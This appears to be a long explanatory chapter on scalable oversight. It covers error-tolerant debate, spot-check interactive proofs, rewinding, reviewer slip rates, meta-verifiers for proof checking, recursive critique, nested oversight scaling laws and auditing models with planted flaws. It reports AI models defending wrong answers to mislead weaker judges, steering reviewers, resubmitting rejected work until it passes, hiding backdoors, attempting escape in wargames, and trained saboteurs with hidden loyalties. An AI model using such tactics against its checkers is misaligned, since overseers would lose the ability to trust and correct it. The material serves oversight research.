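Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turned this idea into a rule for debates. Debate theory imagines a long procedure that consults people at many points and would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full. The debate then saves the cost of running most of it. On this picture, the full procedure has to cope with human error by itself. It can average out random errors by asking again, but it can only avoid systematic ones by asking different questions, which Irving thought was a lot to expect. He assumed instead that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. (If overseers do know about a weak spot, they can hopefully deal with it separately.)

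In Irving's version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may reject the human's answers on a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total, and he doesn't have to justify his choices. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, he can replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds even if up to a fraction ε of the human's answers are wrong.

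In the earlier example of a literature review of 99 papers, Alice needs at least 50 to support her. A human reader judges each paper, and the parties agree that the reader is wrong about at most 10% of them, so Bob may overwrite up to nine answers. Alice therefore needs the reader to approve at least 59 papers, because with only 58, Bob could bring the count down to 49 and she would lose.

This protects against the reader's mistakes even though nobody has identified them. If the reader is wrong about nine papers or fewer, one option open to Bob is to overwrite exactly those answers with the correct ones. A claim that survives everything Bob could do also survives that, so it must be true. The cost falls on true claims with thin support. If 55 papers really do support Alice and the reader judges every paper correctly, Bob can still overwrite nine answers and defeat her. (Li and colleagues'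 limit on sensitivity also rejects thin majorities, but its purpose is to help Bob find Alice's false answers, not to guard against the judge's.)

The rule also changes what happens when a party distrusts the checker. In the case of the landlord and OpenAI's grader, someone who objected to the grader would have had to show that it misread the exchange, and the other side could have disputed every piece of evidence. Under Irving's rule, the objector uses part of a fixed allowance, and the other side has nothing to dispute. The checker's answers stand unless the allowance covers them. Instead of arguing open-endedly about the checker, the parties argue only about the size of the allowance, which they can settle before they know whose case it will help.

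### A fraction of which questions?

In the example, the 99 papers were the natural set to count errors over. But most debates could depend on any of a huge range of questions, so "wrong on 1% of questions" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much weight each question gets.

Irving described two ways to assign the weights, based either on the questions people normally face or on those that trained debaters bring to the judge. These two sets of questions can be very different. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and nearly all of those are probability puzzles. If debaters learn to turn every dispute into a probability puzzle, the judge could be wrong in most debates and still have an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions. Overseers can find out what debaters ask by running them and recording their questions, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary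 questions. With either distribution, they still have to assume an error rate for the judge.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised another problem in a comment on the post. His example replaces the judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will stop. Alice wants to establish that some program T stops, but she can't prove it herself. If ε counts all possible programs equally, the answers that bear on T are a tiny share of the total. Bob can overwrite all of them and stay within the allowance, so Alice loses even though the oracle is never wrong. Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. In Irving's detailed protocol, he does. Irving replied to Dai's comment but did not answer this objection.

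Counting errors over all questions lets Bob erase all the relevant evidence. Counting them only over the questions that matter to the debate would limit him to overwriting a small share of the answers about T, but this requires a much stronger assumption about the judge. Someone who is wrong about 1% of all questions might be wrong about half the questions in a debate on statistics, so the parties would need to agree on an error rate for each kind of debate. Even then, the judge may exceed that rate on exactly the topics that people argue about.

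Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the overseers' questions have no answer key. Irving suggested two methods. Overseers can sometimes pay for more experts and more time to get better answers, then compare the judge's usual answers with those. This also requires knowing the right distribution of questions, which Irving agreed is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing." The resulting number has no connection to how often the judge errs. If useful work stops at an ε of 2% and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the rule no longer guarantees anything. A losing party could point this out, and the dispute about the judge would resume as a dispute about ε.

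Assuming a single error rate may be too simple. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and that these mistakes are fairly random. Manipulation and flattery cause errors in a predictable direction. An AI debater can't tire the judge before the debate starts, but it may well be able to flatter or mislead the judge during it, which would push the error rate above the one the parties agreed on.

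### Writing down Bob's list

Bob's set is also too big to write down. Even if every question fit into 100 letters, a table with an entry for each possible question would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. After Bob has seen the main question, the overseer saves a copy of him, called Cliff. When the debate reaches a question for the judge, the overseer asks Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer and then resets Cliff to its saved state, so Cliff can't base its choices on what it has already rejected. To enforce the limit on rejections, the overseer tests Cliff on a random sample of questions. With an allowance of 1% and a sample of 1,000, Cliff should reject about ten, while a copy that rejected 5% of questions would reject about 50. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the overseer saved Cliff,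 so both know what Cliff will do.

Cliff has to decide what to reject before the debate shows where Alice's argument is going, which could take an enormous amount of advance thought. Irving wondered whether the overseer could build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from question to subquestion, but he didn't see how. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the overseer can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance. Limited computing power is also a problem, because a realistic Bob can only reject sets of questions that a fairly small program can describe. Irving expected some guarantee to survive this restriction, though he wasn't confident.

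### Doing without an opponent

Allowing for errors can also remove the need for a second debater. Debate assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth, an assumption that Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) considered especially worrying in *How to Avoid Debate*. They returned to the interactive proof, an older idea from cryptography in which a single powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who asks it questions. Classic interactive proofs can cover a very wide range of calculations, but not those that consult an oracle such as human judgment.

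No better method can fix this for every calculation. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with a proof that no efficient protocol with a single prover works for all calculations that use an oracle. For example, suppose a million people each answer yes or no, nobody can predict their answers, and the conclusion depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. A dishonest model can reverse the conclusion by misreporting one answer. A verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check nearly all million to be confident of finding it. In a debate, an honest opponent could point to it.

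Chen and colleagues therefore limit their main protocols to robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They count this fraction over only the questions that the computation itself asks, which is the narrow count that would have helped Alice with program T. Changing one answer can alter later questions that depend on it, so the definition also requires the result to stay the same despite these knock-on effects, as long as the fraction of answers changed directly stays within ε. They consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much.

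Robustness makes spot checks sufficient. The model commits to an answer for every question that the computation would put to the human, and then proves by standard methods that these answers lead to its conclusion. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, because a robust computation would otherwise have given the right result. The verifier picks t of the answers at random and asks the human those questions. The chance that the verifier misses every wrong answer is less than

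(1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε at 5% and 90 checks, this is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of human answers, so 90 checks are enough whether the computation uses a thousand or a billion. A smaller ε requires many more checks. To keep the risk at 1%, the verifier needs 459 if ε is 1% and about 4,600 if it is 0.1%.

These checks compare the model's answers with the human's, so they can expose a lying model but not a mistaken human. Both kinds of error count toward the total that a conclusion can tolerate. Suppose a conclusion would still hold if up to 10% of its answers were changed, and the human is wrong about up to 5% of the questions involved. The model can then lie about only another 5% before the conclusion becomes unreliable. The verifier needs 90 checks in this case, whereas 44 would be enough if the human were always right.

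For tasks that aren't already robust, Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against careless errors, which differ from person to person, but much less well against systematic ones. If most people share a misconception about a question, a panel of 50 will usually give the same wrong answer as one person.

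The paper also has a protocol that doesn't require robustness and queries the oracle only once. It works when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Engineers can convert any database into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for human judgment.

### Rewinding the model

A model that knows which answers the verifier will check can get those right and lie about the rest. It therefore has to fix all its answers beforehand, but there may be too many for the verifier to receive and read. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the model instead sends a short digital fingerprint of its answers, as servers do when settling disputes over outsourced calculations. The number of human answers needed is proportional to 1/ε, but a model with enough computing power to break the cryptography could cheat. Another of their protocols is secure however much computing power the model has, but it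 requires much more work from the verifier, and the number of human answers grows with the number of levels of dependence between questions.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to make the model commit to its answers. An overseer who runs the model on their own machine can save its state and restore it later. In the paper's protocol, the verifier lets the model work out all its answers and then saves its state. The verifier asks for one piece of the work, rewinds the model to the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the other requests, so its replies can't depend on them. Its answers are as fixed as if it had written them all down beforehand. Irving's overseer resets Cliff for the same reason.

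Rewinding keeps the number of human answers on the order of 1/ε, and the guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. It also avoids cryptography, whose security rests on unproven assumptions. Guan and colleagues note that AI is increasing scrutiny of those assumptions, and they question whether oversight should depend on them.

The test of the protocol used the same kind of weak digit classifier as the original debate experiment, this time as the oracle. Each computation queried the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether most of the views pointed to a particular digit. The smallest computations used 256 views (2⁸) and the largest used about 67 million (2²⁶). The result of a typical computation would stay the same even if about 30% of the oracle's answers changed. The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and between 74 and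 80 at every size, to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a trillion. For the largest computations, this was 840,000 times fewer queries than running the full computation.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs as designed, but the task was easy. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority just as well without the model's help by sampling a similar number of views. The protocol is only necessary when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the one in the experiment did neither. They also picked 50 images whose results were already fairly robust. For the largest computations, the model took about 60 times as long as running them directly would have, although this ratio should shrink if each query goes to a slow oracle such as a person. And because the classifier defines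 the right answer, the protocol confirms only the classifier's majority verdict, not which digit is in the picture.

Rewinding also has to be complete. If a dishonest model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset, it can keep track of earlier requests, and the guarantee fails. This is hard to ensure for AI agents that work with files and outside services.

### When the person checking slips

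These protocols accept the human's answer whether or not it is right. But people often carry out checks that have a correct result, such as comparing two times on a schedule, and they sometimes make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how many such checks a reviewer should make.

The running example is an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet ten requirements, such as that no speaker is due in two rooms at once. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. If a check fails, the organizer rejects the schedule. Once enough checks have passed, the organizer accepts it.

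Now suppose the organizer slips on 1% of checks. A bad schedule breaks at least one of the ten requirements, so a check that the organizer carries out correctly has at least a 10% chance of exposing it. With slips, the chance is at least 0.99 × 0.1, or 9.9%, and a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 90.1%. In general, if a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

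1 − c(1 − q)

The chance of passing 29 checks in a row is then at most 0.901²⁹, or 4.9%.

Slips also hurt good schedules, because a single misreading is enough to reject one. A good schedule is only sure to get through if the organizer makes no slips at all, which over 29 checks has a probability of 0.99²⁹, or 75%. About one good schedule in four could therefore fail. (A rougher calculation simply adds the 1% slip rate to the 90% chance of missing a conflict. It calls for 32 checks to hold false acceptance below 5%, and a true claim survives those about 72% of the time.)

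More checks make false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common. It takes 45 checks to bring false acceptance below 1%, but as few as 64% of good schedules may then be accepted. With 22 checks, at least 80% of good schedules are accepted, but as many as 10% of bad ones may be too. No number of checks guarantees both at most 5% false acceptance and at most 20% false rejection, because the first target requires at least 29 checks and the second allows at most 22. If the slip rate were cut to 0.75%, 29 checks would just meet both targets. Zhang and colleagues prove that when suitable review lengths exist, they form an unbroken range, provided that the reliability of each round doesn't depend on the length of the review. In one of their examples, each correct check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and any review of two to 11 rounds meets both targets.

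The number of checks depends mostly on how much each one can reveal. The table uses the same 1% slip rate and 5% limit on false acceptance.

| Chance that one correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim survives them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 30% | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 5% | 60 | 55% |
| 1% | 302 | 5% |

In the last row, a true claim is about as likely to pass as a false one, so the review is worthless. This happens when a reviewer samples from a list of 100 requirements and a single violation makes the claim false. A robust claim belongs near the top of the table, because it can only be false if a large share of the items that support it are wrong. Robustness therefore reduces the number of checks and also protects true claims from the reviewer's mistakes.

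For a list of only ten requirements, checking each one once works better than random sampling. The organizer will miss a conflict only by making a mistake on a requirement that the schedule breaks, which happens at most 1% of the time, and will accept a good schedule at least 90% of the time. Sampling is useful when the list is too long to check in full.

Replacing one hard check with several easy ones can also help. Zhang and colleagues consider an AI system that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. A reviewer can redo the whole multiplication or use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, which picks a random column t of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bt) equals Ct. If C is wrong, this test exposes it at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues gave both reviews the same total effort and aimed to accept at most 5% of false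 claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Redoing the multiplication is exact in principle, but they assumed a 6.2% chance that the reviewer would make a mistake, so it missed the 5% target. Five of the smaller tests held false acceptance to 3.3% and passed at least 91.1% of true claims. Four tests would have accepted too many false claims, and six would have rejected too many true ones. The comparison depends on made-up figures for how taxing each task is. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as they assumed, it would have met both targets too.

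Nobody has yet tested these reviews on people, and the slip rate is hard to establish. The 1% limit has to hold at every point in the review, whatever the AI has done so far. A low average over many reviewers isn't enough, because the AI might present accurate records in a confusing layout that causes more slips. A systematic slip also violates the assumption. If the organizer always misreads times from another time zone, they will never check those requirements correctly, and drawing the same requirements again doesn't help.

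Each check must also have a known chance of exposing an error, which an ordinary conversation doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it freely. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told it was facing a smaller model, though the increase could be due to chance. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet wasn't trying to deceive, and Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones. An AI's success in answering objections may therefore be very weak evidence that its answer is right if the questioner doesn't know what to ask.

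### Running out of rounds

People also get tired, so Zhang and colleagues cap the number of rounds in each review. The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. In the ten-requirement example, each passed check multiplies the score by 1/0.901, or about 1.11. To limit false acceptance to 5%, the reviewer accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before the score reaches 20. The 5% limit holds however the AI adapts its answers and whenever the review stops.

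Reviewers will want to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, but an AI could exploit this by steering them toward harmless parts of the schedule. The proposed solution is to reserve a fixed share of rounds for random checks. The AI can't tell which kind of check it is facing, and each pass earns only as much credit as the random share justifies. Clarifying questions earn no credit but still use up a round.

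This caution can prevent good work from being accepted. In one example, a schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, the reviewer slips on 10% of checks and the review is limited to 20 rounds. The reviewer would need 332 passes to reach the threshold with a random check in every round, or 1,663 with random checks in only a fifth of the rounds. No schedule, good or bad, can therefore be accepted within 20 rounds. More rounds wouldn't help, since a reviewer with that slip rate has almost no chance of getting through 332 checks without a mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend better checks and better tools, such as a display that puts the two records side by side.

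The authors describe a claim rejected by default as "not accepted, not shown to be false," and suggest telling users whether a claim was shown to be false or only not accepted. Rejecting by default guarantees that the review ends on time, and an AI system that needs approval gains nothing by prolonging it. But the rule favors anyone who would benefit from a rejection, so choosing who loses by default also determines who bears the burden of proof.

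The budget covers one review of one fixed claim. If the AI revises its schedule after a rejection, a new review begins, and the theorems don't limit the total risk across several attempts. If each review has a 5% chance of passing a bad schedule, an AI that keeps submitting bad ones has about a 51% chance of getting one through within 14 tries.

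## Checking the checker a fixed number of times

A checker may need only one or two further levels of review. A reviewer rules on the checker's objections, perhaps someone rules on the reviewer, and then the process stops. The main reason to think this is enough is that refuting a mistaken objection takes less work than finding a real flaw. For example, if a conference organizer misreads a time and rejects a sound schedule, the organizer names the two sessions that supposedly clash, and a colleague can look them up and see within a minute that they don't. Finding a real clash might take an afternoon.

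A single review can greatly reduce the share of good schedules that fail. The organizer who slips on 1% of checks makes 29 of them on a schedule with ten requirements. On the worst assumptions, 25% of good schedules fail and 4.9% of bad ones pass. If a colleague reviews every objection and rules correctly 95% of the time, a false objection survives on only 0.05% of checks, and the share of good schedules that fail drops to 1.4%. But the colleague also dismisses one real objection in 20. If the organizer then drops the matter, the share of bad schedules that pass rises to 9.7%. A third person could still improve these figures, but by much less.

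The calculation assumes that the colleague's mistakes are unrelated to the organizer's. The colleague's review can't catch a real clash that the organizer overlooks, because there is no objection to review.

### A judge for the verifier's objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the most fully developed version of this idea. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A program can't check such proofs mechanically, so DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. In training, a verifier that used the required format earned a reward of

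1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This formula rewards a verifier for giving the right score, whatever its reasons. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 4, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that overlooks step 4, invents a mistake in step 9 and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. Anyone who disputed the verdict could show that the objection to step 9 was baseless, even though the verdict was right.

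To fix this, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the verifier's objections are real and justify its score. Experts graded some of the verifier's written analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score earned no reward if its analysis was graded zero. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

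Both figures come from the meta-verifier. Since the verifier was trained to earn high grades from it, part of the rise could come from the meta-verifier overrating some analyses. Experts could settle this by grading analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which, but the published figures include no such comparison.

The second level also gives the model that writes the proof a reason to admit its mistakes, which then don't need to be disputed. DeepSeek's model has to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depends on that assessment (the other 76% depends on the proof). If the proof is worthless, the model earns the full 24% for accurately describing the flaws and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect.

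DeepSeek went on to use the meta-verifier to label new proofs for further training, in five steps:

1. The verifier analyzes a proof n separate times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
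5. Otherwise, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

With n analyses and m assessments of each, the procedure takes at most n + nm model runs, or 48 when n is 8 and m is 5. It completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

The procedure guards against false objections much better than against missed flaws. A false objection has to get past a majority of assessments in at least k analyses. Repetition is the only protection against missed flaws. If each analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognize that type of flaw, all 64 will miss it and the proof will get a perfect score.

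Discarding unresolved proofs makes sense for training data, where losing one proof hardly matters, though it may remove the cases the verifier could learn the most from. An overseer who has to decide whether to accept a particular proof can't discard it, and needs either the human expert or a rule about who loses when the models can't agree.

Human experts did grade the system's best competition proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, the system had a proof that passed all 64 of its own verification attempts. When it fell short, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These results are good evidence that the whole system can judge competition proofs, but they don't show how much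 the meta-verifier contributed, because the system also made many attempts at each problem and checked each one many times.

### Comparing a second level with more checks

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvancedMathBench* that AI checkers often reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. Experts marked the errors in 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

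To compare the reasons, Kong and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as a meta-verifier. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Yet the same model was one of the weakest when it checked proofs itself, and gave sound reasons for rejecting only 32% of the invalid ones. As a meta-verifier, it could read the experts' analysis of each proof, which makes judging an objection very easy. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such analysis to read.

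Kong and colleagues also measured what a meta-verifier adds to training. They trained one verifier on its verdicts alone and another on the meta-verifier's grades, then tested both on 94 new proofs. They scored the verifiers by balanced F1, an average of the accuracy on valid and invalid proofs that drops sharply if either is low. The meta-verifier raised balanced F1 from 66.4 to 69.0. It also raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 67.3% to 72.1%, a difference of at most four or five proofs. Other changes helped more. Balanced F1 reached 79.1 with extra training proofs, including repaired ones that were now correct, and 82.1 when the system also accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks.

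Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *ScalePRM*. They had a model grade every step of AI-written solutions to math problems, and used the grades to train smaller checkers. Some grades came from a second look, in which the model criticized and then revised its own grading, and others came from a vote among 16 separate gradings. The table shows how well the resulting checkers found the first wrong step in a solution, again as an F1 score. One type of checker gave only verdicts, while the other explained each verdict before giving it.

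| Source of the training grades | Verdicts only | Verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One grading | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One grading, then a second look | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then a second look | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

A second look clearly improved on a single grading. Adding one after a vote gained 0.3 points for one type of checker and lost 1.3 points for the other. Voting gave the best results but took 16 gradings, whereas a second look took only a critique and a revision, so an overseer on a tight budget might reasonably prefer the second look. The test was also hard for meta-verification, because the critic was the same model as the grader and probably missed the same errors.

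Some of the gains that researchers report for AI meta-judges come from discarding low-scoring verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a panel of meta-judges that improved the precision of AI verdicts by more than 15% by scoring each verdict and throwing out those below a threshold. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but leaves the other cases undecided.

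In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 415,000 examples, of which 52,016 showed meta-verification, or how to assess a verifier's judgment. They didn't test a version without the meta-verification examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown. For the 2026 IMO, they relied on repeated checks. Two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

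In a test on 300 proofs, this panel accepted 1.1% of those that a jury of three AI models from other companies judged incorrect, and rejected 81.3% of those the jury judged correct. Accepting proofs with 14 favorable judgments out of 16 would have cut false rejections to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%. NVIDIA could be strict because a rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or submit it if it found nothing better. A developer whose model fails a safety review might not get another chance.

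The second version of the checker was useful to the panel because it made different mistakes from the first. The stricter version accepted eight incorrect proofs on its own, and the other rejected six of them. Adding a third version made the panel worse because it removed only two more proofs, both of them correct. One accepted proof deserved no marks, but all three versions had given it full marks all eight times.

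The same problem appeared at the competition itself. Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifier and the outside AI jury had both estimated about 32, because both overrated its proofs on two problems, which the official graders gave one point each. If an outside jury of AI models makes the same mistake as the checker, its agreement only makes the wrong score look more reliable.

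### Critiques of critiques

If judging an objection is easier than finding it, then judging a judgment of an objection might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They compared it to a manager reviewing a subordinate's assessment instead of every detail. Their 32 participants, all college graduates, worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level of critique, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, then chose a final answer. At the second level, another participant also read two first-level critiques before choosing. The third level added two critiques of critiques.

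| Accuracy | Answering alone | First critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| High school math | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |

People at the third level were also more confident than those who answered alone, and took no longer. However, each third-level answer drew on six earlier pieces of work, and some of the improvement would have come from any method that combined seven people's efforts. When Wen and colleagues took a vote among seven independent answers, accuracy in math was 85.9%, which accounts for about 20 of the 27 points the third level gained over answering alone. Voting helped less in English, where accuracy reached 57.0%. On a Chinese reading test, a vote among first-level critiques did exactly as well as the second level.

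The results were less encouraging when AI models wrote the answers and critiques and people made only the last judgment. This is closer to what overseers would have to do, and Wen and colleagues chose questions that were hard for their participants. Two models of different sizes each worked on a math test and an English test, giving four settings. People were much more accurate with one level of AI work to read than alone, and in one setting their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 59.4%. But in three of the four settings, people were less accurate at the third level than at the second. In the fourth, accuracy fell at the second level and recovered at the third. The drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they may be due to chance, but accuracy did not keep rising with each level as it had among people.

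With no people involved, the extra levels helped even less. Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, had to choose an answer after reading two earlier attempts. When only one was right, it chose correctly between 52% and 56% of the time at every level. When both were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but when the reviewers below all make the same mistake, the next reviewer still has to notice it without help, which is as hard as the original task.

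### When trust has to pass through every level

An extra review of an objection is optional, since the overseer still has the checker's original verdict if the review proves useless. In recursive reward modeling, however, each level depends on the ones below, because a person rates each new agent with help from earlier agents and a new reward model learns from those ratings. The overseer sets the number of levels based on how hard the final task is, so a party that dislikes a rating can't add a level by complaining.

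Trust in the assistants extends to the agent they help evaluate only if several conditions hold. Each assistant's work must be easier to evaluate than the task it helps with, or the series will never reach a task a person can evaluate alone. For example, someone who can't judge a novel may be able to judge a summary of one chapter. The assistants' reports must also contain what the person needs to know. And each reward model must predict the person's ratings even for unfamiliar behavior, because the next agent will drift toward whatever scores well.

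Finally, errors must not build up. Suppose a fraction eₖ of the ratings at level k are wrong. At the next level, new mistakes add a fraction b, and each error from below causes a errors on average. Then

eₖ₊₁ = b + a·eₖ

Suppose b is 2% and the first level is also wrong 2% of the time. If a is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 4% however many levels there are. If a is 1, each level adds two points, so the rate is 10% at the fifth level. If a is 1.5, the rate at the fifth level is 26%. The value of a will stay low if a person compares several assistants' reports and notices when they conflict, and will rise if an agent learns to exploit an assistant's blind spot.

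In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a similar chain is to succeed. In their version, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher than the other is expected to win ten games out of 11.

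Suppose the final opponent's general ability is Δ points above the first overseer's, and n equal steps cover that gap. Let A be the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, for example because catching a lie is easier than telling one. If both sides benefit equally from extra general ability, the overseer's chance of winning each step is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))

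Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. Each extra step makes every game easier but adds another chance to fail. The table shows the results for a gap of 800 points.

| Levels of oversight | Overseer's advantage is 400 points | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
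| 10 | 23.0% | Less than 0.1% |

When the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, four levels are best, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Without an advantage, a single level is best, though it almost always fails. Engels and colleagues proved that in that case a single level is best for a gap of any size. Adding levels therefore helps only if the task favors the overseer.

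To find out whether real tasks do, they had language models play four games:

- Mafia, in which a group tries to identify a secret killer
- Debate, with a model as judge
- Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it
- Wargames, in which a model tries to escape from a fictional AI company

They then calculated how well nested oversight would do against an opponent 400 points stronger than the first overseer, using the best number of levels for each game. The chance of success was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. It was 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who flips a coin would score 50%.

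In Backdoor Code, two levels were best for a middle range of gaps. For larger gaps, one level was best, because stronger models improved faster at planting working backdoors than at finding them. In the other three games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of levels rose with the gap.

These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues played only single games and calculated the results for longer chains as if each step were independent. An untrustworthy model that went undetected at one level could help the models above it, weakening the chain. The opponents were also ordinary models instructed to misbehave. The calculation treats a model as trustworthy once its overseer has won, although catching a backdoor in a model's code doesn't make the model safe to use as the next overseer.

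### Testing auditors on planted flaws

Developers can also test the checker in an AI-assisted audit by training a model to have a known flaw and asking an auditor to find it. The planted flaw serves as an answer key, so a grader only has to decide whether the auditor's report describes that flaw. This is much like the task that gpt-oss-120b did so well when it had the experts' analyses. Developers still need to check the grader against human judgments, because an auditor may describe the flaw vaguely or get only part of it right.

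*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents that Anthropic built. The first investigates a model with no hint of what is wrong. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden flaw in a test model only 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess. Running many copies and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the copies probably tended to fail together, or the combining agent sometimes passed over the right answer.

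The second agent builds tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The third agent looks for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten planted behaviors. An auditor does much better when someone tells it what to look for, but in a real audit the most serious flaw may be one that nobody has thought of.

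Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. Some models readily confessed when asked, which a model competently hiding something would not do, so the researchers trained the models to resist confessing. How much an auditing tool helped then varied greatly with how they had trained the target model. A developer could fairly object that an auditor's success rate on one set of planted flaws is weak evidence of how well the auditor would find flaws that arise by accident.

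All 56 models have something to find, so measuring how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model requires adding clean ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested two clean models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither clean model. But the test included only five models. An audit that catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one that wrongly flags half of all clean models would clear both one time in four.

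## Making false challenges and false rulings costly
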